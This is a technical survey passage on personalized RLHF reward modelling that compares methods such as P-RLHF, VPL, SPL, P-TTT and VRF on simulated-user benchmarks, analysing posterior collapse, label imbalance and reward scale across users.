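The length experiment shows this because the workers share no preference about length. With ten training workers, the model using $e_0$ predicted 55.34% of unseen workers' choices correctly, and ordinary DPO predicted 55.37%. With 40 training workers, the figures were 57.85% and 57.58%. In the ten-worker experiment, 64% of the 11,373 validation pairs from unseen workers had labels favoring the longer summary. If each model ranks the longer summary first equally often whether the label favors the longer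 or the shorter one, an accuracy of about 55% means that it ranks the longer one first in roughly 70% of pairs. Its rankings would then be correct about 30% of the time for an unseen worker who prefers short summaries.

Two models with similar accuracy can still rank individual pairs differently, but the generated summaries also suggest that these two behave alike. Summaries written with $e_0$ were about as long as those from ordinary DPO, and both were longer than the starting model's. Until new users supply labels, P-RLHF therefore treats them as an ordinary model would, including the minority whom an ordinary model serves badly.

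The majority here is a majority of labels, which may not be a majority of people. In the Reddit data from the earlier version of the paper, the most active of the ten workers supplied 5,244 training comparisons and the least active 1,209, so the most active worker counted more than four times as much in $e_0$ as the least active. Dividing each label's loss by the number of labels from that person would give everyone equal influence, but it would also give a lot of influence to each label from people who supplied only a few.

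A size penalty leads to a different generic vector. When $\alpha$ is 1, the loss alone does not determine $e_0$. If the loss also includes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|o_u\|^2$ for each user, the best $e_0$ for any given set of user vectors is their unweighted average. When the reward is an inner product, the reward this $e_0$ gives a response is the average of all users' rewards for it.

The response chosen more often in the pooled data can have the lower average reward across users. In the college-admissions example, the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant is chosen more often, but the answer that mentions it has the higher average reward. For an unknown user, a user-agnostic loss would therefore lead the model to rank the answer without the Pell Grant first, while a size penalty with $\alpha = 1$ would lead it to rank the other answer first.

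The pooled probability is the best guess about what a stranger will choose, so it suits a vector that stands in for unknown users, while the average is the natural center for a penalty that keeps users' vectors close together. P-RLHF uses one $e_0$ for both purposes, and with a size penalty and an $\alpha$ below 1, $e_0$ would end up between the two. A developer could instead store two vectors, one as the center for the offsets and one for people with no labels, but a new user's rewards could then jump at the first label, when the model switches from one vector to the other.

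## Simulated users, and networks that ignore the vector

Researchers need to know a person's taste to test whether a user vector captures it. They can only estimate a real person's taste, so most tests use simulated users that label responses by a fixed rule. Poddar and colleagues built two such populations for VPL because no large dataset of preferences from people with differing opinions existed. They call this a key limitation of their work.

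### Three simulated populations

For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals, and every comparison pairs sentences about two different animals. The two groups of users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The groups therefore agree on five of the six possible pairs of animals. A second version, Pets Divergent, keeps only the comparisons of cats with dogs.

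UltraFeedback-P reuses a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user picks the response with the higher score on one of these qualities. UF-P-2 has two users, for helpfulness and honesty, and UF-P-4 has four, one for each quality.

The two versions differ in which pairs they keep. For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or were undecided. That left about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs, or about 6%, on which the users clearly disagreed. For UF-P-4, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, and then each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. Two or three of the four users can still agree on a pair.

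PersonalLLM builds its users from ten existing reward models. Each user has their own set of weights on the ten models and prefers the response with the higher weighted total. Suppose two of the models give response A scores of 2 and 0, and response B scores of 1 and 3. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prefers A, by 1.8 to 1.2, while a user with equal weights prefers B, by 2 to 1. Users can therefore differ by degrees, unlike the types in the other two datasets. But every user's reward is a blend of the same ten rewards. Methods that blend shared reward functions assume this structure, so PersonalLLM may favor them.

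### VPL against one shared model

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with an ordinary reward model that all users share. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three runs, and the Llama figures come from a single run:

| Test | Language model | Shared model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all matchups | GPT-2 | 94.92% | 100% |
| Pets Divergent | GPT-2 | 63.27% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
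| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-2-7B | 47.17% | 76.41% |

A shared model can get five of the six Pets matchups right for everyone. If all six are equally common, it must also get about 70% of the cat-dog comparisons right to reach 94.92% overall. This is possible only because one group supplied more of the labels than the other, and Poddar and colleagues confirm that their datasets are imbalanced. Information about the user raises accuracy on the cat-dog comparisons from about 70% to 100%, but it raises overall accuracy by only 5 points.

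Even an excellent shared model would score about 50% on UF-P-2, because the two users disagree on every pair and any single ranking is right for only one of them. VPL's 25-point lead with GPT-2 is real, but filtering the data to contested pairs makes it look more important than it would be in ordinary use. If those pairs are 6% of the original data, a 25-point gain on them adds about 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

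The filter also makes the user easy to represent. One user's ranking is always the reverse of the other's, so the reward network needs to learn only one ranking and whether to reverse it. The encoder has to infer a single bit. Let $a$ be the probability that the network ranks a pair correctly when it has the right user, and $q$ the probability that the encoder identifies the user. The accuracy is then

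$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

because a network with the wrong user is right exactly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

The single-user test gives a rough value for $a$. When every label came from the user who judges by honesty, VPL and the shared model both scored about 77%, so that was the limit for both models when there was nothing to infer about the user. If the same limit applied to UF-P-2, VPL's 76.41% with Llama-2-7B would mean that the encoder identified the user 99% of the time. This is only an estimate because the two tests use different pairs, but it suggests that most of VPL's remaining errors came from misjudging the responses and few from misidentifying the user.

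Identifying the user was also easy because the encoder's labels come from a small fixed pool of pairs, 16 in the Llama experiment. Each pair has two possible answers, so the encoder receives only 32 different labelled comparisons, each thousands of times during training. On UF-P-2, any one of these answers identifies the user, so the encoder could memorize which answers belong to which user without learning what makes a response helpful or honest. A company that asks all its users the same 16 questions could use such an encoder, but the result doesn't show that VPL can infer a taste from choices it has never seen.

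UF-P-4 is harder because some of the labels in the pool don't distinguish between certain users, and the encoder has to tell four types of user apart. VPL beats the shared model there by 8 points. Poddar and colleagues also tested a model that predicts a distribution of rewards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. Like the shared model, it has no information about the user. With GPT-2, it did no better than the shared model on either version of UltraFeedback-P. With Llama-2-7B on UF-P-2, it scored 49.51%, about 2 points above the shared model but no better than chance.

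### Mistakes in the user's answers

Poddar and colleagues also tested what happens when users answer inconsistently. They trained VPL on clean labels, then reversed some of the labels that the encoder received at test time. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the labels were reversed, but fell to the shared model's level when half were reversed. It did better with more labels per user.

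This is what one would expect if the encoder only has to infer one bit. Suppose that it counts how many answers point to each user, picks the user with more, and guesses if there is a tie. If each answer is reversed with probability 0.25 and $a$ is 0.77, the formula above gives:

| Labels from the user | User identified correctly | Accuracy on UF-P-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 68.6% |
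| 8 | 92.9% | 73.2% |

With half the answers reversed, the count carries no information and accuracy is 50% however many labels there are.

Independent random mistakes are the easiest kind to correct, because they cancel out as the number of labels grows. But real people make more mistakes on some questions than on others, and someone who consistently misreads a question will repeat the mistake. The test also doesn't cover mistakes in the training labels, from which the encoder learns what an answer means.

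### How a network comes to ignore the vector

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (March 2026) reports that VPL often fails on UltraFeedback-P with newer language models. The researchers trained it with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On UF-P-4, they found posterior collapse at every KL weight they tried, meaning that the encoder gave every user nearly the same distribution.

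The researchers suggest two reasons why the network ignores the vector. First, human feedback is noisy and hard to compress, so early in training the vector is an unreliable guide to the user. Second, the reward network also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many labels without the vector. For example, if everyone prefers the correct answer to the wrong one, the network can learn that preference from the text.

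A small model shows how these two problems can reinforce each other. Let the user be $u = 1$ or $u = -1$, with opposite preferences on every pair. The encoder outputs $z = au$, where $a$ now stands for how much information about the user it passes on. The reward network multiplies $z$ by a number $b$, so that the predicted gap in favor of the user's actual choice is $ab$. The loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(ab)$, and its derivatives are

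$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -b\,\big(1-\sigma(ab)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -a\,\big(1-\sigma(ab)\big)$$

The encoder's gradient is proportional to $b$, and the reward network's is proportional to $a$. The encoder therefore learns slowly to put information into the vector when the reward network makes little use of it, and the reward network learns slowly to use the vector when it contains little information. With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5, each gradient is about 0.22. With both at 0.01, each is 0.005, and with both at zero, training can't change $a$ or $b$.

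The random noise in $z$ makes this worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both numbers are small, the average loss is approximately

$$\ln 2 - \frac{ab}{2} + \frac{b^2}{8}$$

The last term is the loss added by noise in the prediction. Whenever $b$ is more than twice $a$, the reward network can lower the loss by reducing $b$, which also weakens the encoder's gradient. The network can therefore learn to ignore the vector before the encoder has learned to produce a useful one.

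The training curves in *Swap-guided Preference Learning* fit this account. At first, VPL's encoder gave different users different means and variances, but these soon drifted to the values of the standard Gaussian prior.

The explanation based on the text doesn't apply to pairs on which two equally common users always disagree, because only the user's identity helps to predict those labels. The dataset in this experiment evidently included pairs on which users agree, because the shared model scored about 62% on the two-user version. If every test pair has one label from each user, the users must agree on at least 24% of pairs for a single ranking to reach 62%. The dataset has the same name as the one Poddar and colleagues used, but the accuracies in the two papers aren't comparable.

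### Detecting collapse

Collapse can be hard to detect from accuracy alone, because a collapsed model still predicts as well as a shared model. The researchers used several more direct checks. They counted the vector's active coordinates, which are those that vary between samples of users' labels. They also measured how much worse the predictions became when they replaced $z$ with random noise from the prior. In collapsed runs, the noise made almost no difference.

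In another check, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons before giving them to the encoder. The swapped comparisons describe an imaginary user who disagrees with the original one every time. If the encoder gives both users the same vector, that vector can't represent what either of them prefers.

On Pets, VPL collapsed with the 8-billion-parameter model but not with the 3-billion-parameter one. In the collapsed run, the difference between the original and swapped means fell to zero. In the 3-billion-parameter run, the two means began close together, then moved apart until one was roughly the negative of the other, $\mu_{\text{swap}} \approx -\mu$. The variances stayed the same. This makes sense because reversing someone's answers reverses the preferences they express but doesn't change how many answers they gave or how informative the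 questions were.

Pets may be too simple a test, though. The encoder receives only comparisons of cats with dogs, so reversing the answers of a user who prefers cats produces the answers of a user who prefers dogs. The mirrored means may therefore show only that the encoder learned to separate the two groups. On UF-P-4, reversing the answers of a user who values honesty would produce a user who prefers dishonest answers, and the dataset contains no such user.

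Active coordinates don't prove that a vector is useful either. On UF-P-2, VPL had 88% of its coordinates active with the 3B model and 91% with the 8B model at the middle KL weight, but beat the shared model by only about 0.1 points with each. Its vectors varied between samples of labels but gave the reward network little information about the user. For instance, they could have reflected the topics of the labelled comparisons, which vary between samples but are the same for every type of user. The only direct measure of the benefit is to compare predictions made with a user's own vector to those made with someone else's.

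### Training on reversed labels

SPL, the method that the same researchers propose, makes the mirrored pattern part of the training objective. For each user, the encoder processes the original labels and the reversed ones. Let $\ell$ be the list of log-variances that the encoder outputs. The guidance loss is

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

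where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term is 0 if the means point in opposite directions, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way. The second term is smallest when the variances don't change. Its weight $\eta$ is 0.1, and the whole guidance loss enters the objective with a weight of only 0.00001.

This loss gives the encoder a gradient even when the reward network ignores the vector, which should break the cycle described above. But the loss doesn't require the means to be large. The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, −2) are opposites, and so are (0.001, 0.002) and (−0.001, −0.002), but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide the difference between the second two. This may be why adding the guidance loss to VPL by itself had mixed results on UF-P-4. With the 3B model, it raised the share of active coordinates from zero to 46% and accuracy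 from 57.0% to 57.6%. With the 8B model, it did not prevent collapse. The researchers instead attribute the small effect to the use of a single Gaussian, which they say can't represent complicated preferences.

SPL's second component, the flow, takes a sample $z_0$ from the Gaussian and changes it in two steps, each of which scales and shifts the vector by amounts that depend on a further output of the encoder, the context $c$. The researchers split this context using the reversed labels:

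$$c_d = \tfrac12(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac12(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

If $c$ is (3, 1) and $c_{\text{swap}}$ is (−1, 1), then $c_d$ is (2, 0) and $c_s$ is (1, 1). Reversing the user's labels changes the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ as it was. The flow uses $c_d$ only for shifts and $c_s$ only for scales:

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s)\odot z_{k-1}$$

The options someone chooses can thus move their vector, while information that doesn't depend on those choices, such as which questions they answered, can only change its length.

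The paper proves that this split gives a smaller upper bound on the departure from the mirrored pattern than an ordinary flow does, under the same assumptions about both networks. This doesn't establish that the actual departure is smaller. The experiments are better evidence for the split. On UF-P-4, SPL with an ordinary flow scored 59.5% with the 3B model and 60.6% with the 8B model, and the split raised these scores to 61.6% and 62.2%.

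### Accuracy with and without collapse

These are the results of the full method, including the modulation layer, averaged over three runs:

| Language model | Method | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Shared model | 57.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3B | VPL | 99.7% | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3B | SPL | 100% | 63.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 8B | Shared model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
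| Llama 8B | VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 8B | SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

On UF-P-4, VPL does no better than the shared model, as expected from a collapsed encoder. SPL gains between 4 and 5 points on UF-P-4 and about 1 point on UF-P-2. VPL's 75.3% on Pets with the 8B model is puzzling because it is 15 points above the shared model, even though the researchers observed collapse in this case. Either some information about the user still reached the reward network, or VPL learned to favor the larger group's animal more consistently than the shared model did.

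The gains are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report results for a reward network given the user's true type instead of the encoder's vector. If that network scored 64% on UF-P-2, SPL's 63.7% would be close to the best possible result. If it scored 75%, SPL's encoder would be missing most of what matters about the user.

The guidance loss improves accuracy even though its weight is tiny. With the 3B model on UF-P-4, accuracy was 61.6% at the chosen weight, about 61% at weights 10 and 100 times larger, 59.7% at a tenth of the chosen weight, and 58.5% without the guidance loss. Without the loss, 79% of the vector's coordinates were still active, close to the 82% with the full method. Since the vector did not collapse without the guidance loss, the loss seems here to have made an already active vector more informative.

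SPL also depends on how many labeled comparisons it receives per user. The normal setting provides up to eight. When it received only two to four, SPL scored 58.1% with the 3B model, against 56.9% for both VPL and the shared model. Its lead over the shared model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

### A comparison by the makers of a rival method

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested VPL and SPL against their own method, P-TTT, which gives each user a modified weight matrix. They used two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and four labelled comparisons per user from a shared pool of 100. MRM, another of the methods they tested, starts from weights chosen to be easy to adapt and then fits each user's weights on a set of shared reward functions. They also tried putting the four labelled comparisons directly into the prompt. The table shows averages over three runs:

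| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen | UF-P-2, Llama | UF-P-4, Qwen | UF-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 49.9% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 50.6% | 58.8% | 59.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Labels in the prompt | 53.3% | 51.9% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 70.7% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
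| P-TTT | 75.4% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

VPL's scores on UF-P-2 suggest that it collapsed, ranking responses consistently but ignoring who the user was. The test has 832 choices. If every pair appears once for each of the two users, a model that ranks responses the same way for both gets exactly 416 right, whatever its ranking. VPL averaged 417 correct with Qwen and 418 with Llama. Random guessing would also average 416, but the score would typically vary by about 14 choices, or 1.7 percentage points, from run to run. VPL's scores varied by only 0.07 points with Qwen and 0.21 with Llama.

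This contradicts the 2024 result, in which VPL scored about 75% on UF-P-2. The two versions of the dataset are similar in size and both contain only contested pairs, so the data probably doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues gave the encoder four labels instead of eight, used different language models, and kept test prompts out of the training targets. Four labels were clearly enough to identify the user, because P-TTT reached 75.4% with the same number.

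Researchers proposing a new method have less reason to tune its rivals well. Wang and colleagues ran the original code for each method and followed its developers' tuning instructions, but VPL is evidently sensitive to its settings, and someone who knew it better might have avoided the collapse. The comparison shows that VPL is easy to get wrong, but it might still work on this data.

SPL's results are also much weaker than in its own paper. It improved on the shared model by 2.8 points on UF-P-2 with Qwen, though its score there varied a lot between runs. In the other three UltraFeedback-P tests, it improved by less than 1 point. On UF-P-4 the gain was 0.5 to 0.7 points, compared with more than 4 in the original experiments. Part of the drop probably comes from using four labels, since the SPL paper's test with two to four labels gave a gain of only 1.2 points.

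### Using the labels without their direction

Putting the labelled comparisons into the prompt led to a different failure. On the UF-P-2 training data, the comparisons raised Qwen's accuracy from 48% to 97% and Llama's from 50% to nearly 100%, so the models were using them. But on new pairs, Qwen scored only 53.3% and Llama 51.9%.

Wang and colleagues examined this by reversing labels, much as SPL did, but they measured the effect on predictions instead of on a vector. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the user's comparisons, and kept only cases where every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the target pair. They counted how often the model changed an initially correct prediction. A model that used the labels correctly would change it every time. The prompted models changed it in 14% of cases and P-TTT in 78%.

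The prompted models may have used the comparisons to identify the training example. Four pairs drawn from a pool of 100 can form about 3.9 million different sets, and the UF-P-2 training data has only 7,516 examples. Almost every example therefore has its own set of comparisons, so a model can memorize which answer goes with which set without learning what the labels mean. Poddar and colleagues make this harder by pairing each training choice with several different samples of the user's labels. Wang and colleagues instructed Qwen to pay attention to the labels, but this did not help much. The share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

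P-TTT responds to reversed labels because it adds the preferred responses' features and subtracts the rejected ones', so reversing all the labels reverses the total change to the user's weights. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a single layer, this also exactly reverses the change in the reward gap. Let $M_0$ be the gap before the model sees the user's labels and $\delta$ the change due to the labels:

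$$M_{\text{user}} = M_0 + \delta, \qquad M_{\text{reversed}} = M_0 - \delta$$

If $M_0$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1, the gap goes from 1.5 to −0.5 and the model's preference reverses. If $M_0$ is 2 instead, the gap goes from 3 to 1 and the model still prefers the same response. The model can therefore keep a strong shared preference, such as for a correct answer over a wrong one, even for a user whose labels favor the opposite.

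### When simulated users mostly agree

PersonalLLM gives very different results depending on which pairs the test includes. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the shared model scored about 50%, so the pairs probably divided the users evenly. Lee and colleagues tested their method, VRF, on versions of PersonalLLM where the shared model scored above 90%. They varied how much the users' weights differed:

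| Method | Very diverse | Moderately diverse | Nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 90.4% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

These figures are averages over users in the training data and users outside it. Even the "very diverse" users mostly agree, since one ranking is right for 90% of their choices. Personalization can therefore add at most 10 points, and VRF adds about half of that. Three other personalized methods, PAL, LoRe and PReF, also did worse than the shared model on the very diverse users, scoring between 87.7% and 89.0%.

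Collapse can't fully explain VPL's results here. A network that ignored the vector should match the shared model, but VPL scored 3 to 4 points below it at every level of diversity. The vector must have done some harm, perhaps by adding noise to the rewards or by letting the network overfit the training users. On data where users mostly agree, a bad vector can lower the score more than a good one can raise it.

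Lee and colleagues' tests of VRF's components suggest that a pull toward a single center is part of the problem. With the very diverse users, VRF scored 95.3% with its usual prior, which has several centers, and 93.3% with no prior. With VPL's prior, a standard Gaussian, it scored 91.7%, only 1.3 points above the shared model. Removing the term that keeps VRF's shared reward functions apart also reduced accuracy to 91.7%. Each of these last two changes removed almost three quarters of VRF's advantage over the shared model.

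### How diverse the training users must be

If users in the training data hardly differ, a model has little evidence about the ways in which people can differ. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a theorem about how quickly a model can learn to personalize. He assumes that user $i$'s reward for a response is an inner product of personal weights $\lambda_i$ and features $\phi$ that a shared network computes:

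$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The learner is not given the weights or the features. It repeatedly offers a user some responses, records which one they pick, and updates its estimates. Kang measures its performance by regret, the total reward that users lose because the learner's top-ranked response isn't the one they would like best.

The theorem requires users' weights to cover every direction in the feature space that can change which response is best for someone. If they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates has bounded regret, meaning its total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it runs. Otherwise, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. Under the same condition, a model trained on a fixed dataset can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of labels that grows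 only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Kang measures coverage with the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users, a matrix he calls $G$. If the learner's features differ from the true ones by a vector $g$, the effect on users' scores is

$$g^\top G\, g = \text{average over users of } (\lambda_i\cdot g)^2$$

Suppose the features are length and jargon, and the users' weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An error of size $\delta$ in the length feature contributes $\delta^2$, but the same error in the jargon feature contributes nothing, because neither user cares about jargon. Their choices would therefore give the learner no signal for correcting it. If the population also includes users with weights (0, 1), making three equal groups, the error in the jargon feature contributes $\delta^2/3$ and can be detected from the new users' choices.

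The theorem is compatible with personalization even without enough diversity. Logarithmic growth is slow, and the logarithm only doubles between a thousand and a million interactions. But that rate is a minimum, and a particular learner could do worse. The result also assumes a fixed, finite set of users, each with a single best response to every prompt that beats all others by some minimum margin. With a fixed set of users, it isn't obvious how often the condition fails in practice. An error that changes someone's best response must also change that person's scores, so it already contributes to the average.

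The practical risk is greater for people who join later. The two users in UF-P-2 differ along one direction, so one direction is enough to serve them. Their labels don't train a model to learn features for tone or level of detail, and if a new user cares about these, there may be no way to weight the existing features to represent that taste. PersonalLLM's users can differ along at most ten directions, one for each of its reward models, and its "unseen" users are new blends of the same ten. Good accuracy on them shows that a model can place a new person within a range of tastes it already covers.

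## Comparing and optimizing rewards across users

A user vector lets a reward model rank responses for one person, but preference labels don't put different people's rewards on a common scale. This is a problem when developers train a single language model or robot controller for many users.

### What the numbers mean for two users

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses, so rewards can include an arbitrary constant that varies by user and prompt. The labels do determine the size of the difference, but it measures how consistently a user chooses one response over the other, which may have little to do with how much they care.

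Suppose that Ana picks response A over response B 99% of the time, and Ben picks A 73% of the time. A trained model might give them these rewards:

| User | Response A | Response B | Gap | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

If an assistant gives Ana response B and Ben response A, Ana's reward is 5 and Ben's is 2, even though Ana almost always rejects B and Ben prefers A. Adding 10 to Ben's rewards for both responses would make his reward higher than Ana's without changing any predicted preference.

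Ben's smaller gap doesn't prove that he cares less, either. Someone with Ana's firm preference who clicks at random half the time would pick A about 75% of the time and get a gap of 1.1.

Averaging rewards across people treats consistent choices as a sign that more is at stake for them, so carelessness can also change which response looks best for a group. In the college-admissions example, the average reward gap favored the answer that mentions the Pell Grant by 0.24, because the students who need the grant almost never chose the other answer. If those students clicked at random 10% of the time, their gap would shrink from 4.6 to 2.8, and the average would favor the answer that leaves the grant out by 0.12.

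The example Poddar and colleagues use to illustrate the scale problem doesn't involve scale. Two states have rewards of 100 and 50 in one model and 50 and 0 in another, and both models fit the labels equally well because they differ only by a constant. Doubling all of a user's rewards would normally change the fit, because it makes the predicted choices more consistent. But if a user never contradicts themselves, a larger scale always fits better, so the learned scale depends on incidental details such as how long training runs. The simulated users in Poddar and colleagues' maze experiment always prefer the state closer to their goal, which may be why the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different user vectors.

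### When users share one policy

A policy is the model that acts on the rewards, such as a language model that writes responses. Developers can give it the user's vector as an input and train it to increase the average reward over all users. If the policy currently picks A with probability $p$, the gradient of a user's expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

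At $p = 0.5$, this is 1.15 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben, so Ana's rewards change the policy 4.6 times as much. If the policy can distinguish users and trains for long enough, it can still learn to serve both. Otherwise, the user with the larger reward scale can outweigh the others. Suppose the policy can't distinguish Ana from four people who each prefer B by a gap of 1. The average reward is then (4.6 − 4)/5 = 0.12 higher for A than for B, so the policy learns to give all five people response A.

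A penalty for moving away from the starting model also affects users unequally. With $\beta = 2$ and even starting odds, the best policy gives response A to Ana 91% of the time and to Ben 62% of the time. Users with small reward scales therefore get less personalization.

Some training methods remove these differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. If all the responses are for the same user, Ana's rewards of 9.6 and 5 become +1 and −1, and so do Ben's rewards of 2 and 1. But rewards of 5.01 and 5.00 also become +1 and −1, so a trivial difference trains the policy as strongly as an important one.

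*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference group. This keeps the contrast between prompts where a user's rewards differ a lot and prompts where they barely differ. In a test where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the next film a person watched from four options, it was correct 65.77% of the time, against 63.79% with ordinary GRPO. However, the reward was mainly for a correct answer, which has the same scale for everyone, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles rewards learned from comparisons. In those rewards, the arbitrary constant can vary by prompt, so a response may score above the user's past average only because of its prompt. This should cancel out over many samples, but it makes the updates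 noisier.

DPO avoids the problem because it trains directly on the comparisons. For a single label, the gradient of the loss with respect to a user's reward gap never exceeds 1, however large the gap becomes. A user's influence therefore depends mostly on how many labels they supply and how well the model already predicts those labels.

### Replacing rewards with probabilities

VPL's remedy is to replace a state's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to a sample of alternatives. For a state $s$, a user vector $z$ and a set of alternatives $C$, the new reward is

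$$\tilde r(s,z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s'\in C} \sigma\big(r(s,z) - r(s',z)\big)$$

This always lies between 0 and 1. Any constant added to the user's rewards cancels, because the formula uses only gaps. In the following examples, each user has three states to compare, and each state's new reward is its average probability of beating the other two:

| User | Raw rewards | New rewards | Best minus worst |
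|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly consistent | 4, 2, 0 | 0.93, 0.50, 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Less consistent | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.68, 0.50, 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Never inconsistent, large scale | 40, 20, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Never inconsistent, smaller scale | 10, 5, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.99 |

A fourfold difference in scale almost disappears in the last two rows but shrinks only to a factor of 2.4 in the first two, so people who contradict themselves still have less influence on a shared policy. The remedy therefore works better for simulated users than for real ones.

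The new reward preserves each user's ranking, because raising a state's original reward raises every probability in the average. But the new reward also depends on which alternatives are sampled. If most of them are poor, a good state and an excellent one both score close to 1, so training gives the policy little incentive to reach the excellent one. For a language model, the alternatives should be other responses to the same prompt, since rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. Poddar and colleagues tried the method only on control tasks. In their language experiments, they measured the reward model's accuracy but didn't train a policy.

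Two simpler fixes did worse than the probabilities in the maze. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean failed badly, which makes sense because the arbitrary constant can make the mean negative. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1, so dividing changes nothing. The equivalent rewards 0, −1 and −2 have a mean of −1, so dividing turns them into 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the user's preferences. Dividing by the largest reward gave decent results.

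### The control experiments

Poddar and colleagues tested whether VPL's rewards can train a policy that adapts to its user. They simulated four tasks:

| Task | What depends on the user | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Which location a moving point should reach | 2 or 10 locations |
| Object placement | Where a robot arm should put a box | 2 locations |
| Placing a bowl | Where in the home a robot should leave it | 5 locations, up to 100 users |
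| Tidying a kitchen | Whether to sort items by material or by function | 5 items |

For the first two tasks, they trained the reward model on 5,000 and 10,000 sets of labelled comparisons. They then took recorded movements without rewards (4 million steps in the maze and 5,000 trajectories for the robot arm), drew a user vector from the prior for each trajectory, and used it to calculate the rewards. They trained a policy on these recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which needs no new trials. The policy received the same vectors as input. At test time, the encoder inferred each user's vector from a few labels. They used 1,000 comparison states to calculate the probability-based rewards.

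Poddar and colleagues plot the success rates, averaged over five random seeds, but don't list the values. In the maze, the policy trained on a shared reward model went to the wrong goal, while VPL's policy did about as well as one trained with the true rewards. VPL also placed the box correctly and mostly found the right place for the bowl. In the kitchen, it sorted the items perfectly if it could ask about enough of them. Some items belong in the same place under both systems, so asking about those reveals nothing about the user.

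VPL was almost guaranteed to beat the shared model, because a policy without information about the user can reach the right place at most half the time when there are two equally common goals, and a tenth of the time when there are ten. The comparison between VPL's raw and probability-based rewards is more informative, because both use the same information about the user. The probability-based rewards improved the trained policies, which supports the claim that reward scale was an obstacle. With the robot arm, though, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well.

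In the two household tasks, the robot picks the option with the highest reward. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect that choice, so Poddar and colleagues used the raw rewards.

### Picking the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling applies the same rule to a language model's responses, choosing the one with the highest reward for the user's vector. Adding a constant to a user's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which response is chosen. The language model needs no further training, and the same model can be used for every user.

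The number of responses, N, controls how strongly this optimizes the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a larger N as selecting from deeper in the tail of the reward distribution. The chosen response has an 8% chance of being in the top 1% under the user's reward when N = 8, and a 63% chance when N = 100.

Lee and colleagues tested best-of-N with N = 8 on PRISM users who weren't in the training data. GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses in different styles, each reward model picked one, and GPT-5.1 read the user's profile and compared that pick with the shared model's pick. Their method, VRF, had the highest win rate in every group of users, including those with only three to five labelled comparisons. But they report win rates relative to the lowest one in the experiment, so the results rank the methods but don't show how often any of them beat the shared model. The eight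 styles also came from descriptions of VRF's shared reward functions, which may have given VRF an advantage.

### When the best response is no response

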